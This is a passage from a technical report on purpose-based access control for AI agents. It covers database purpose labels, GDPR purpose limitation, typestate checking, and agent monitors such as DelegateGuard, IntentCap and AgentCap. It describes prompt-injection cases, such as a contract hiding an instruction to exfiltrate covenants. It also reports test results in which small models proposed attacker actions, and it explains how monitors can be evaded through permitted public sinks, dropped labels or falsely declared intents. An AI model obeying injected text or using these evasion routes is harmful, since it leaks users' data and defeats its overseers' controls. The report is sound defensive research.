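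They had not yet implemented the query rewriting, so they altered the test queries by hand. They also set every label to allow everything, so the experiment measured how long the checks take, not whether they filter correctly. For an agent, this time hardly matters, because one model call takes far longer than a few bit comparisons.

### Who writes the label and who vouches for the query

In Byun and Li's design, labels follow from a privacy policy that the customer has accepted. If a customer refuses third-party marketing, the label on their record prohibits the `Third-Party` purpose. Records about children under thirteen carry further prohibitions. Ordinary users can read labels, but only trusted staff such as privacy officers may change them.

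Labelling every item by hand is impractical, so Byun and colleagues let items inherit labels. A label on a document applies to its sections but not to documents it links to. Items within the document can override a *weak* label but not a *strong* one.

The finance register shows how inheritance can go wrong. Suppose the finance department gives the whole register the weak label `finance/pay`, and the employee labels the test entry `finance/test`. The published algorithm adds the new allowed purposes to the inherited ones rather than replacing them, so the test entry would permit both uses and the payment would go through. To block the payment, the employee would also have to prohibit `finance/pay` on that entry.

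A false label has the same effect as a misunderstood one. If the employee marks the test account `finance/pay`, the check passes and the money goes to the wrong place. If somebody marks the real account `finance/test`, the check blocks the payment and the supplier has to wait. The database cannot detect either mistake because it only compares labels.

The access purpose can be false too. Byun and Li consider three ways of establishing it:

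- The user states it.
- The company registers each application with a fixed purpose.
- The system infers it from the context, such as the user's job, the data requested and the time of day.

They choose the first and add a check on the user's role. For example, only members of the email marketing team whose task is to send service updates may state `Service-Updates`, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. This check establishes that the user is allowed to state the purpose, but not that it is their actual purpose. Somebody whose job includes both testing and paying could state `finance/test`, read the test account and then pay money into it. The database has no control over what happens after it returns the row. Byun and Li say that information flow is outside their concern, and they leave for future work a "sticky" policy that would stay with the data wherever it went.

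If an agent's model writes the query, it also writes the purpose. A model that has misread the task or followed an injected instruction may state whichever purpose gives it access to the row. Another component therefore has to supply the purpose, from either the agent's permission or the user's request. Registering applications also looks more attractive for agents than it did for databases. Byun and Li reject it for complex programs that use data for several purposes, which include general assistants. But a payment tool can serve a single purpose, and its developer could have it look up the account number itself, always with the purpose `finance/pay`.

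### Purpose limitation in European law

Byun and colleagues cited American privacy statutes, but more recent work usually starts from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(b), which lawyers call purpose limitation, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is "incompatible with those purposes" (quoted in Baker McKenzie, 2019).

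The rule leaves room for new purposes as long as they are compatible with the original one. Article 6(4), reproduced by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, sets out how to decide this when neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use. The organisation has to weigh several factors. Recital 50 of the regulation, as given in DATUREX's *Looking for an external Data Protection Officer*, lists five:

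- any link between the original purposes and the new ones
- the context of collection, including what people could reasonably expect
- the nature of the data
- the consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards in both the original and the new processing

The list of factors is not exhaustive. Suppose a pharmacy holds addresses for delivering medicines and wants to use them to warn customers about a faulty batch. The new purpose is close to the old one, and most customers would expect and welcome the warning. Nearly every factor would weigh against selling the same delivery records to an insurer.

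An order relation can't reproduce this kind of judgement because its result for any two purposes is fixed. The legal answer for the same two purposes may depend on whether the data concerns somebody's health and whether it is encrypted.

Compatibility between purposes also need not be transitive, as an order must be. Hogan Lovells, citing a 2013 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, note that a new use becomes harder to justify the further it is from the original purpose. Each purpose in a series could therefore be compatible with the one before it, while the last is incompatible with the first. If a company encoded "is compatible with" as ≤, its system would have to allow data collected for the first purpose to be used for the last.

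In practice, somebody has to make the legal judgement beforehand and store only its result in the label. Whether a query that passes the check also complies with the law depends on how good that judgement was. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) brings labels slightly closer to the law by adding a third set to each label, for purposes that are acceptable only under stated conditions.

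EU law on this may change. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), EU member states approved a text in October 2026 that would generally give companies that train or use AI a legal basis for processing personal data. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and activist, called it a digital expropriation, and critics object that it would permit processing because of the technology involved, whatever the purpose. This account of the text comes from noyb, a group that campaigns against it. The text is only a negotiating position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

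The GDPR covers only personal data, so it would say little about most of the accounts in the finance register.

### Checking purposes before a program runs

*A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2026) presents PurPL, a language that checks a program's use of data before the program runs, whereas a database checks each query as it arrives. PurPL relies on *typestate*, in which a variable's type records its current state as well as the kind of data it holds. For example, a type checker can track whether a file is open or closed and reject any line that would read it while it is closed. In PurPL, the state is the set of purposes for which a piece of data may be used, and the program can add purposes with `grant` and remove them with `revoke`.

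Their main example is a patient who joins a clinical trial on obesity. The hospital holds the patient's identifier, obesity status and status for sexually transmitted diseases (STDs). The example develops as follows:

1. The patient agrees to share data with a research institute. The program grants the purpose `RI_Trial` to the identifier and the obesity status.
2. The institute's `enroll` function requires `RI_Trial` on both of its inputs. By mistake, the program passes it the STD status. The type checker rejects the line, because that data lacks the purpose.
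3. A programmer corrects the line, and the checker rejects it again. The obesity status also has the purpose `PhysExam`, from a physical examination, and `enroll` asked for data with `RI_Trial` and nothing else.
4. The programmer rewrites `enroll` to accept `RI_Trial` plus any other purposes, which a variable called `rho` stands for. The program now passes.
5. Later, `enroll` passes the identifier to a function that issues press releases and requires the purpose `Press`. The checker rejects this even if the identifier does have that purpose, because `rho` might or might not include it. `enroll` has to declare that it needs `Press` as well.
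6. When the trial ends for this patient, a function removes `RI_Trial` and `Press` from the data. An attempt to enrol the patient again fails.

Each purpose also has its own state, which can change while the patient's data keeps the same label. If the trial's certificate expires, the program can set `RI_Trial` to "suspended", and the checker rejects any enrolment until another function has renewed the certificate.

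In the finance example, a payment function would require `finance/pay`, and a line of code that passed the test account to it would fail before any money moved. But PurPL's purposes form a flat set rather than a tree, so an account labelled only `finance` would fail too, unless the program also granted it `finance/pay`.

PurPL is at an early stage. Montas and colleagues have written a type checker and tried it on the trial and a few other small examples, but they have not yet proved that a program that passes will respect its purposes at run time. They also describe several ways around the check. In one, which resembles the query about incomes, the program sets a variable to "true" if the patient is married and to "false" otherwise, and then publishes it. The checker accepts this because the constants "true" and "false" may carry any purpose, but the published value reveals the marital status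 that the label was meant to protect. Byun and Li prevented the equivalent trick in queries, and PurPL would need information-flow analysis to do the same.

PurPL's second weakness is that it doesn't control who may grant a purpose. The research institute's own code could grant `RI_Trial` to the patient's STD status and then read it. Montas and colleagues point to a related problem in RuleKeeper, an earlier system for web applications. RuleKeeper lists the purposes in a separate file, and the programmer has to make sure that the file matches the code. In both systems, even a thorough check depends on a label that somebody may have written carelessly or in their own interest.

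PurPL also cannot yet handle consent that becomes known only while the program is running, such as a click on a website. Baramashetru, Giannini and colleagues (2025) handle such consent in a language called TyPAOL, which labels data with the person concerned as well as a purpose. If a patient has consented to counselling, for instance, a therapist's program can process the session notes for that purpose but not for research. The type checker works out in advance which consents each method will need, and the running program checks them before the method starts. A method therefore never stops halfway because a consent is missing, and Baramashetru and colleagues prove that the inference of these checks is sound. Similar checks would be useful for agents, since an agent that loses permission during a task may leave it half done.

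### When the reader is a language model

PurPL's checker needs the whole program in advance, but an agent's model usually chooses its next call only after reading the result of the last one. CaMeL plans how data will move before it retrieves any, so its plan is closer to a program that such a checker could examine. But the labels on the register's entries would still arrive only when the plan ran. Montas and colleagues intend to insert run-time checks where a purpose is unknown in advance, and a CaMeL plan would need them too.

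None of the agent defences described so far keeps an authored purpose with the data an agent retrieves. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) limit an agent to what the user's current request justifies, but they attach that limit to the request, not the data. They also compare their design with older kinds of access control, and say that purpose-based access control depends on a declared purpose and does not restrict which tools the model can see.

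The simplest way to bring purpose labels to agents would be to filter at retrieval, as Byun and Li do. Each document would carry a label, its passages would inherit it, and a search for `finance/pay` would return only passages whose labels allow payment. The model would never read the test account, so nobody would need to work out whether the account had influenced the model.

Filtering at retrieval is enough when a task has one purpose, but it can fail when a task has several. Suppose the user asks the agent to check that the test accounts still work and then to pay this month's suppliers. The agent searches the register twice, first for `finance/test` and then for `finance/pay`. Both searches comply with the labels, and the model's context now contains both accounts. If the model mistakenly proposes a transfer to the test account, the filter cannot prevent it, because it acts only at retrieval.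 Byun and Li's database keeps each account number in its own row next to its own label, but in a model's context the numbers are part of one text, and as Costa and colleagues observed, nobody can reliably tell which part of that text led to a given output.

The agent's developer could treat every output as if it depended on the whole context, as a basic planner does. But the test entry can be used only for testing and the real entry only for payment, so an output that may depend on both can't be used for either purpose. The monitor would then block every correct payment as well as the wrong one.

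A more precise method would borrow variables from FIDES and give each account number its own. When the model proposed a payment to `#account_3`, the monitor would compare the purpose of that one value with `finance/pay`. The model could still choose the wrong variable, but a payment to the test account would fail. The rest of the context might influence the model's choice, but it would not affect the account number's purpose.

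Variables help less with prose. If the user wants advice on which supplier to pay first, the model has to read the correspondence, and its answer will be new text that nobody has labelled. A single email may contain an account number for payments, a complaint about a late delivery and a remark about a colleague's health, each for a different purpose. A database can hold separate labels for its rows and columns, but somebody has to divide an email by purpose before labelling its parts.

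## Purposes on permissions: DelegateGuard

Developers can also attach a purpose to the permission an agent uses, rather than to the data it reads. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a reference monitor built on this idea for agents that delegate work to other agents. When agents delegate, an orchestrator passes parts of the user's task to workers. A worker may inherit more permission than its part needs, and may keep that permission after the task ends.

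In the DelegateGuard example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator asks a worker to format it in Markdown. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send all its restrictive covenants to an outside web address first. The worker might send the covenants there, or create another agent with wider permissions than its own. It might also act after the user has cancelled the task, if its permission is still valid.

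### The grant and the conditions on an action

DelegateGuard records each permission as a grant:

> G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant.
- p is the purpose.
- L is the set of labels on the data that the holder may move.
- O is the set of operations, such as reading or transmitting.
- S is the set of sinks, the destinations that data may reach, such as a tool, a memory store or an email address.
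- d is the remaining delegation depth, which limits how far the holder may pass the permission on.
- r records whether somebody has revoked the grant.

Each capability points to one grant and, if another agent delegated it, to its parent capability. The data labels, such as `contract.confidential`, describe the kind of data, not its purpose.

Purposes are strings divided by slashes. A purpose p′ is within p, written p′ ⪯ p, if p′ equals p or begins with p followed by a slash. For example, `finance/pay` is within `finance`, but `finance/payroll` is not within `finance/pay`, because no slash follows `finance/pay` in the longer string. The symbol points the same way as the permissiveness order. The monitor can compare two strings whether or not the set of purposes forms a lattice.

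A proposed action a names the agent hₐ, the purpose pₐ, the operation oₐ, the sink sₐ and the labels Lₐ of the data it would move. The monitor allows it under a capability c only if all six conditions hold:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Holder | holder(c) = hₐ |
| Purpose | pₐ ⪯ purpose(c) |
| Operation | oₐ ∈ operations(c) |
| Labels | Lₐ ⊆ labels(c) |
| Sink | sₐ ∈ sinks(c) |
| Lineage | c and every capability it descends from are still active |

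The check takes one or two microseconds and involves no language model. Its purpose condition compares an action with the permission it uses, which is one of the two parts of the purpose-binding rule. DelegateGuard has no equivalent of the other part, which compares the action with the purposes of its inputs.

### Delegation and revocation

An agent may create a child grant G′ from its own grant G only if:

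- purpose(G′) ⪯ purpose(G)
- labels(G′) ⊆ labels(G)
- operations(G′) ⊆ operations(G)
- sinks(G′) ⊆ sinks(G)
- depth(G′) < depth(G)

The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. The depth must fall with each delegation, so a grant of depth two allows a chain of at most two further agents. These rules apply attenuation, as used in macaroons, to agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of delegation as a downward move in a lattice of capability sets.

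When an agent delegates a permission, *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps the action and resource fixed and allows only the number of calls, the lifetime and the remaining delegation depth to shrink. DelegateGuard also lets an orchestrator remove operations or destinations and restrict the worker to part of the purpose.

Revoking a capability also revokes every capability derived from it. This matters because agent frameworks often queue work, so a worker may start after the user has cancelled the task. The lineage condition then fails, even if nothing else about the worker's permission has changed. The prototype has no expiry dates, so a permission stays valid until someone revokes it. AgentCap's tokens do expire, and in its example policy a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

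Tran-Truong and colleagues argue by induction that, under these rules, every transfer the monitor allows has an unbroken chain of active grants back to the user's authorisation, each narrower than the one before. The argument covers only what passes through the monitor: tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to delegate. A worker that can open its own network connection can bypass the monitor, so they recommend also restricting network access.

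### The contract example

The contract workflow runs as follows:

1. The user asks for the summary. A trusted component called the adapter gives the orchestrator a grant for the purpose `contract.summarize`. It covers data labelled `contract.confidential`, the operations read, transform, transmit and delegate, and the sinks `user.response` and `internal`.
2. The orchestrator delegates the formatting. The worker's grant has the purpose `contract.summarize/format`, the operations transform and transmit, and the single sink `user.response`. Each part is within the orchestrator's grant, so the monitor creates it.
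3. The worker's model reads the hidden instruction and proposes transmitting the covenants to `external.webhook`. The worker holds the capability and may transmit data with this label, but `external.webhook` is not among its sinks. The monitor denies the action.
4. If the worker tries to create a helper that has `external.webhook` as a sink, the monitor refuses the delegation, so the helper never receives the permission.
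5. The worker sends the formatted summary to `user.response`. All six conditions hold, and the user receives the summary.

The sink check blocks the transmission even if the worker meets the purpose condition by stating `contract.summarize/format` as its purpose. The monitor does not have to detect that the instruction in the contract is an attack.

### Where the first grant comes from

The adapter has to turn a request in ordinary language into the orchestrator's grant, which the prototype does with templates. Tran-Truong and colleagues expect a real deployment to combine user confirmation, company policy and a description of each workflow. The language model cannot issue grants. Data labels come from connectors, the software that links an agent to a mailbox or a code repository. By default, unlabelled data may not leave the company, and a new outside destination can be added to a grant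 only if the user or a company rule approves it.

The guarantee therefore depends on the adapter and the connectors. If the adapter grants too much, the monitor enforces the excessive grant as written. The system must still interpret what the user wants, but the design moves that step to where an attacker's text has less influence and an auditor can inspect the result.

### Tests with injected instructions

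The benchmark's five workflows are sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and writing notes on customers. Each has one legitimate destination. In an attack, the worker receives an injected instruction through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The instruction is to send data outside, widen the worker's permissions or act after revocation. This gives 45 attacked instances (5 × 3 × 3), each with a harmless counterpart in which the worker sends what the task requires. A monitor that blocked everything would stop every attack but fail all the harmless cases.

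In tests with scripted actions, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless transmissions. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat this only as a check that the code matches the specification, because every attack breaks one of the written conditions. They view a run over 517,401 Enron corpus emails in much the same way, because the monitor checks labels and destinations, not the text.

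They then put two small open models in the worker's position. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 instances and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. The monitor blocked all of these actions. Stronger models follow such instructions much less often. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, cites a test of 13 frontier models in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded, over 272,000 attempts.

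A longer study used Qwen2.5-7B in 90 runs, half of them attacked. The agents exchanged free-form messages, and when the monitor denied an action, the model received notice of it and could try once more. The model proposed 102 unsafe actions, and in one email attack it proposed the same forbidden transmission again on its second attempt. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84.4%) without the monitor and in nine (20%) with it. The monitor blocked no legitimate actions, and all 45 runs without an attack finished their task.

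All nine leaks occurred in code review. The study attacked each of its five workflows nine times, once for every combination of three channels and three arrangements of agents, so DelegateGuard failed in every attacked code review.

### Comparison with simpler defences

Tran-Truong and colleagues also designed 26 attacks to look for weaknesses in the conditions themselves. Many stay within the worker's existing permissions. They compared DelegateGuard with three simpler defences. An allowlist checks only whether the destination is on the workflow's list. Label-flow control, a simplified version of systems such as FIDES, checks whether data with a given label may go to a given destination. An output monitor blocks outgoing text that contains the secret.

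| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Allowlist | 3 | 0 |
| Label-flow control | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

On this measure, DelegateGuard does no better than an allowlist of permitted destinations. However, it blocked all ten attacks in a further set, while the allowlist blocked none. In five of these attacks, the worker acts after the user has cancelled the task, and in the other five it sends the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. A company whose agents never delegate and send only one kind of data to each destination would gain little from DelegateGuard's more elaborate design.

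The output monitor's perfect score against leaks probably overstates how well it would work in a real company. The monitor searched for a marker that the researchers had planted in the secret, and a company's confidential text has no such marker.

### Errors in the grant

To find out how much depends on the adapter, Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor the same and introduced errors into the grants and labels:

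| Change | Attacks that succeeded, of 45 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| An extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| The same, with data labels missing | 30 | 0 |
| Data labels missing | 0 | 0 |
| Extra labels, an extra operation or extra depth | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label on the data | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong label on the data and in the grant alike | 0 | 0 |
| No permission to transmit | 0 | 45 |
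| A broader purpose | 0 | 45 |

Adding a single outside destination for convenience let through every attack except those that relied on a revoked permission. Most other mistakes either had no effect or stopped the agent from working, which a company would soon notice.

The grant with the broader purpose blocked every legitimate action, although under the prefix rule it should have permitted at least as much as a narrower one. A likely cause is that the broader string was not a prefix of the purposes in the proposals. For example, `contract` does not cover `contract.summarize`, because the rule requires a slash where the string has a dot. If so, the experiment tested a badly written purpose and does not show what happens when a grant's purpose really is too broad.

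### What the purpose condition adds

One family among the 26 attacks tried to exploit the purpose string. Under the prefix rule, a worker with a grant for `contract.summarize/format` can state the purpose `contract.summarize/format/export` and satisfy the purpose condition. None of these attacks succeeded, and Tran-Truong and colleagues say this is because a longer purpose string adds no new labels or sinks. By that explanation, the label and sink conditions stopped the attacks. They never ran the monitor with only the purpose condition removed, so the experiments don't show how much that condition contributes.

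In principle, a purpose on a permission lets the monitor distinguish two actions that differ only in purpose. Suppose a worker may copy details from customer records into the company's customer database to write follow-up notes, but its model proposes writing a credit score for the same customer instead. Both actions have the same operation, data label and sink. If the proposal states `customers/scoring` and the grant is for `customers/follow-up`, the monitor blocks it.

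As with queries to Byun and Li's database, that works only if the stated purpose is honest. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this limit in AgentCap, where the model declares an intent such as `pay_bill` and a policy lists the intents that each tool accepts. They say the declaration prevents a token issued for one declared purpose from being used for another, but they do not treat it as evidence of good behaviour. In DelegateGuard, the condition likewise catches mistakes and prevents a worker from creating helpers with a broader purpose than its own.

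A related condition did make a measurable difference in Muruaga's system. The person who starts the session declares the intent in advance, and the model cannot change it. This declaration is more detailed than a purpose string because it lists the resources and types of action that the task allows. Muruaga simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. The system reduced the success rate of attacks that destroyed data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated records from 90.5% to 12.1%. He credits the intent condition for both reductions.

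Eighteen attacks in this test still succeeded. In fourteen of them, the attacker's action was of the same broad type as actions the declared intent allowed, so the intent condition could not distinguish them. Twelve of these attacks created calendar events and two changed scheduled payments, both of which the system classes as writing. The condition also cannot distinguish a payment to the wrong account from one to the right account, because both are payments.

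### Why a permitted destination can still leak

DelegateGuard cannot prevent leaks in code review because the task's one legitimate destination is a public comment on a repository. The worker handles details of an unpublished security flaw, and a compromised worker can post them in the comment it is supposed to write. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the same problem affects any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and lineage, and ignores the content and volume of the data. If an active grant permits a sink that an outsider can observe, then some execution sends arbitrary secret content through it with the monitor's permission.

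The proof is short:

1. Take a harmless action that the monitor permits, in which holder h sends data labelled L to the observable sink s, using operation o for purpose p.
2. Replace the harmless text with a secret and leave h, p, o, L and s as they were.
3. The monitor bases its decision on the same values as before, so it permits this action too.
4. The outsider reads the secret at s.

The replacement has to carry the same labels as the harmless text. This was easy in the 26-attack test because the worker declared its own labels and could declare none. An empty set of labels always meets the label condition, because it is a subset of every set. Tran-Truong and colleagues say elsewhere that untrusted workers cannot drop labels, but a deployment would have to ensure this. Even reliable labels would not protect the code review, because the reviewer's grant has to cover data about the security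 flaw.

Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated the attacks on three more workflows with destinations that outsiders can observe, and 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. When they modelled every legitimate destination as internal, DelegateGuard had no leaks.

To fix this, they propose adding two checks for observable destinations, but leave building them to future work. A trusted component would decide explicitly which information the agent may release (declassification), and a content monitor would read the outgoing text. Their results suggest that this could work reasonably well, since the four legitimate actions that the output monitor blocked were meant for the user or for internal notes, which a content monitor that read only public comments would not have checked.

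*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that reading the content does not solve. Suppose an assistant may tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting on Monday, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In another, the free days are the same but Monday's appointment is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are correct and neither mentions the interview, but the choice of day depends on it.

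Pandey and colleagues define a purpose violation here as a difference between two runs that agree on everything the purpose allows the disclosure to depend on. A single run therefore cannot violate the rule on its own, and any alarm about a single run is a false alarm. A monitor that looks at one run at a time, as DelegateGuard does, catches none of these violations if it never raises a false alarm. A monitor that compares runs can do better, but it would need many runs to tell a leak from chance because a model's choices are partly random.

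### The payment to the test account

In the finance example, the adapter could give the agent this grant:

> G = ⟨agent, finance/pay, {register.account}, {read, transfer}, {bank}, 0, active⟩

The agent retrieves the test account from the register and proposes the transfer. The monitor checks it as follows:

| Condition | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | agent = agent | Holds |
| Purpose | `finance/pay` ⪯ `finance/pay` | Holds |
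| Operation | transfer ∈ {read, transfer} | Holds |
| Labels | {register.account} ⊆ {register.account} | Holds |
| Sink | bank ∈ {bank} | Holds |
| Lineage | The user's grant is active | Holds |

The transfer goes through and the supplier isn't paid. The grant allows the agent to make payments, so it covers this transfer. The check doesn't use the entry's own purpose, `finance/test`.

AgentCap would probably also allow it. Its example policy checks the recipient of a payment and rejects an account number that comes only from untrusted content, but a company would presumably count its own finance register as trusted.

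DelegateGuard could block the transfer without any new condition if the connector gave test entries a different label, such as `register.test_account`, and the adapter left that label out of payment grants. The label condition would then fail, as it did in the five attacks that sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. This is a sensible solution for a company with two kinds of account, but somebody has to list the acceptable labels for every purpose and update the lists whenever a new kind of data appears. If the entry carries its authored purpose, the monitor can compare that purpose directly with the action's purpose.

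In DelegateGuard's notation, the missing condition is:

> pₐ ⪯ purpose(x) for every x ∈ inputs(a)

This report adds this line, which is not part of DelegateGuard. The set inputs(a) contains all the data the action relies on, including the account number that determines where the money goes, while Lₐ covers only the data the action moves. For the test account, `finance/pay` ⪯ `finance/test` fails the prefix test, so the monitor denies the transfer.

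The new condition helps when the adapter has granted too broad a purpose. Suppose the agent's grant covers all of `finance`. A transfer with the stated purpose `finance/pay` satisfies the grant, but it still cannot use the test account. But the model could defeat the check by stating `finance/test`, which is within `finance` and matches the entry. A grant limited to `finance/pay` would rule out that false statement. With a broader grant, the monitor needs to get the action's purpose from something other than the model that proposes it.

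## Establishing the purpose of an action: IntentCap and intent certificates

If the company registers its bank transfer tool under `finance/pay`, the model cannot label a transfer as a test. But the registration does not show whether the user asked for a payment, so the system still has to establish that from the request.

Three designs from 2026 establish an action's purpose in different ways. IntentCap builds a permission from several sources but lets only the user supply the goal. Zhu and Wang derive a certificate from the user's current request, and use "intent" to mean that request as the user expressed it. AgentCap lets the agent declare an intent and compares it with a list.

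### IntentCap: one source for each field

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe IntentCap in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. The text of the PDFs should determine what goes into the spreadsheets, and perhaps the wording of the issue. It should not influence which repository receives the issue. A list of permitted tools cannot express this restriction, because the tool is the same for every repository.

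IntentCap treats a permission as a form with named fields and lets only one kind of source fill each field:

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | The goal, selected files, permitted destinations and approvals | The steps of the work |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | The user's particular targets |
| Tool schemas | The operations and parameters a tool accepts | The goal |
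| Runtime environment | Values found along the way, such as tool results | Which field a value belongs in |

The last column shows why the separation is needed. A tool result may contain a valid repository name, but it does not show that the user wanted an issue opened there. Likewise, a tool's description cannot authorise a destination, and a workflow cannot extend the user's approval.

The completed form is called a lease, a short-lived capability for one operation. For the GitHub issue, the process is as follows:

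1. A trusted component takes the two files and the repository `org/proj` from the user's message. These set the most that any lease may permit.
2. A language model, called the compiler, drafts a lease for one issue in `org/proj`, with text from the PDFs. It points to the words in the user's message from which it copied the repository name.
3. A deterministic checker confirms that those words exist, that they came from the user, and that the lease stays within the user's authority.
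4. The agent creates the issue, which uses up the lease.

The compiler may narrow what the user authorised, such as by choosing one of two permitted destinations, but it cannot add a destination or an approval. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker can fully control the compiler. If hidden text in a PDF causes the compiler to draft a lease for `attacker/repo`, the checker finds no such name in the user's message and denies the lease. The same check catches accidental errors, such as mistaking a table heading for the repository name.

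The checker relies on the source of each input. IntentCap determines that source by the input's position, so anything in a user message normally counts as user intent. Documents that the user pastes into a message are an exception, and the prototype doesn't let their text fill any field that carries authority.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker wrongly accepted none of them. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When they removed the boundaries between all four sources, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied (94%). When they merged only two sources, it accepted between 43% and 50%. The published results cover only three of the six possible pairs, so they don't fully support the claim that every boundary is necessary. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the checker against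 attacks on a live agent or attackers who target the labelling, or measured the delay that the checks add.

In the finance example, the result depends on how the user identifies the payee. The user asks the agent to pay Acme but doesn't know the account number. That number comes from the register, so it belongs to the runtime environment. On a strict reading, the register cannot fill a destination field, and the checker would refuse both the real account and the test account. Zheng and colleagues allow values that come through a selector authorised by the user, which could presumably be "the account listed for Acme". But if the employee had copied Acme's name into the test entry, that entry would match too, and a payment to it would go through.

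### A certificate for the current request

Zhu and Wang put their check in a gateway between the agent and the company's tools. The gateway already enforces fixed permissions, which are often broad because the same agent does many jobs. For each request, the gateway also creates a certificate that can remove permissions but not add them. Only the authenticated user message can determine what the certificate allows. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory may help the model plan, but they cannot widen the certificate.

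A certificate contains:

- a hash of the request and identifiers for the user and application, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere
- the classes of action it allows and denies, such as read, summarise, create, delete and export
- resource bounds, such as a record number or a range of dates
- effect bounds, such as a maximum number of items
- a confidence score for the interpretation
- a review mode, which limits how far an action may go without a person's approval
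- an expiry time

The gateway applies the certificate twice. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, it first hides the export tool from the model. After the model proposes a call to one of the remaining tools, the gateway checks that call:

> class(t) ⊆ allowed, class(t) ∩ denied = ∅, x is within the resource bounds, and e is within the effect bounds

Here t is the tool, x is the call's arguments, and e is the call's estimated effect. If the user asked for a new entry of 23.50, a call that creates an entry of 2,350 fails the check even though it uses the right tool.

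If a call passes, the gateway can run it, ask the user to confirm it, calculate its effects in advance or save it as a draft. It runs the call immediately only if risk is low and confidence is high. If confidence is low, it asks the user what they meant.

A wrong certificate cannot take the agent beyond its fixed permissions, but keeping the agent within the request depends on the certificate being accurate. In Zhu and Wang's tests, three open-weight models identified the class of action correctly for 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact resources for only 18% to 58%.

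The full system's results show this weakness. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, no unsafe action ran, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts. Of these, 24 had an inflated amount, and in the other 16 a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. A person reviewing the drafts might catch such errors, but the trials included no reviewers.

The absence of unsafe actions is also less impressive than it looks, because hardly any actions ran. In 108 trials with legitimate tasks, the agent completed none without review. It produced a draft in 36, and the model's call was malformed in 67. Zhu and Wang did not repeat these trials with the gateway alone, and in a separate scripted test the gateway prevented every unsafe action without any certificates. After looking at the failures, they wrote stricter rules for amounts and resources and reanalysed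 the logs with them. The unsafe drafts fell from 40 to none, but the legitimate ones fell from 36 to 15. The tasks were synthetic, and the models are weaker than the best of 2026, which would probably write more accurate certificates.

Zhu and Wang add that a certificate supports a decision about one action but does not prove that every later use of the returned data respects a purpose. In the earlier disclosure example, one certificate could allow the agent to read the suppliers' account numbers and the next could allow it to send them to the marketing agency. Each action would fit its own request, but neither certificate records why the company collected the numbers.

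### AgentCap: an intent that the agent declares

In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, the model that proposes a call also declares the intent behind it. The policy for the `send_money` tool accepts two intents, `pay_bill` and `send_payment`. Before issuing a token for one call, the monitor checks seven conditions:

- The monitor has not confined the agent after earlier misconduct.
- The policy covers the requested capability.
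- Sensitive arguments, such as the payee, have acceptable sources.
- The capability's list includes the declared intent.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any other token that the call requires, such as one for reading the balance.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The intent condition stops an agent from obtaining a payment token when its declared intent is to check an invoice. The declaration also gives auditors a record to compare with what the agent did.

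However, a model can easily declare a false intent. In the AgentDojo tests, the model saw the list of accepted intents in each tool's description. A model under an attacker's influence only has to pick `pay_bill` to satisfy the condition, whatever the user asked for. The other conditions then have to stop the attack, above all the check on where the payee came from. That check may also pass if the attacker wants a payment to an account that the company trusts, such as a second payment of the same invoice.

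AgentCap as a whole reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran five scenarios to isolate parts of the design, but none isolates the declared intent, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

Honest mistakes in a declaration can also block an agent's later actions, because every refusal lowers its trust score. With the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8, and one refusal reduces the score to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The example policy requires 0.8 for payments. By the published formula, the agent would need 79 normal actions to get back to that level.

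### "Sort out the supplier's invoice"

If a user in the finance department writes "sort out the supplier's invoice", they could mean checking the invoice, disputing it or paying it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context do not determine which actions the user wants. The same request may be clear if the user has just complained about an overcharge.

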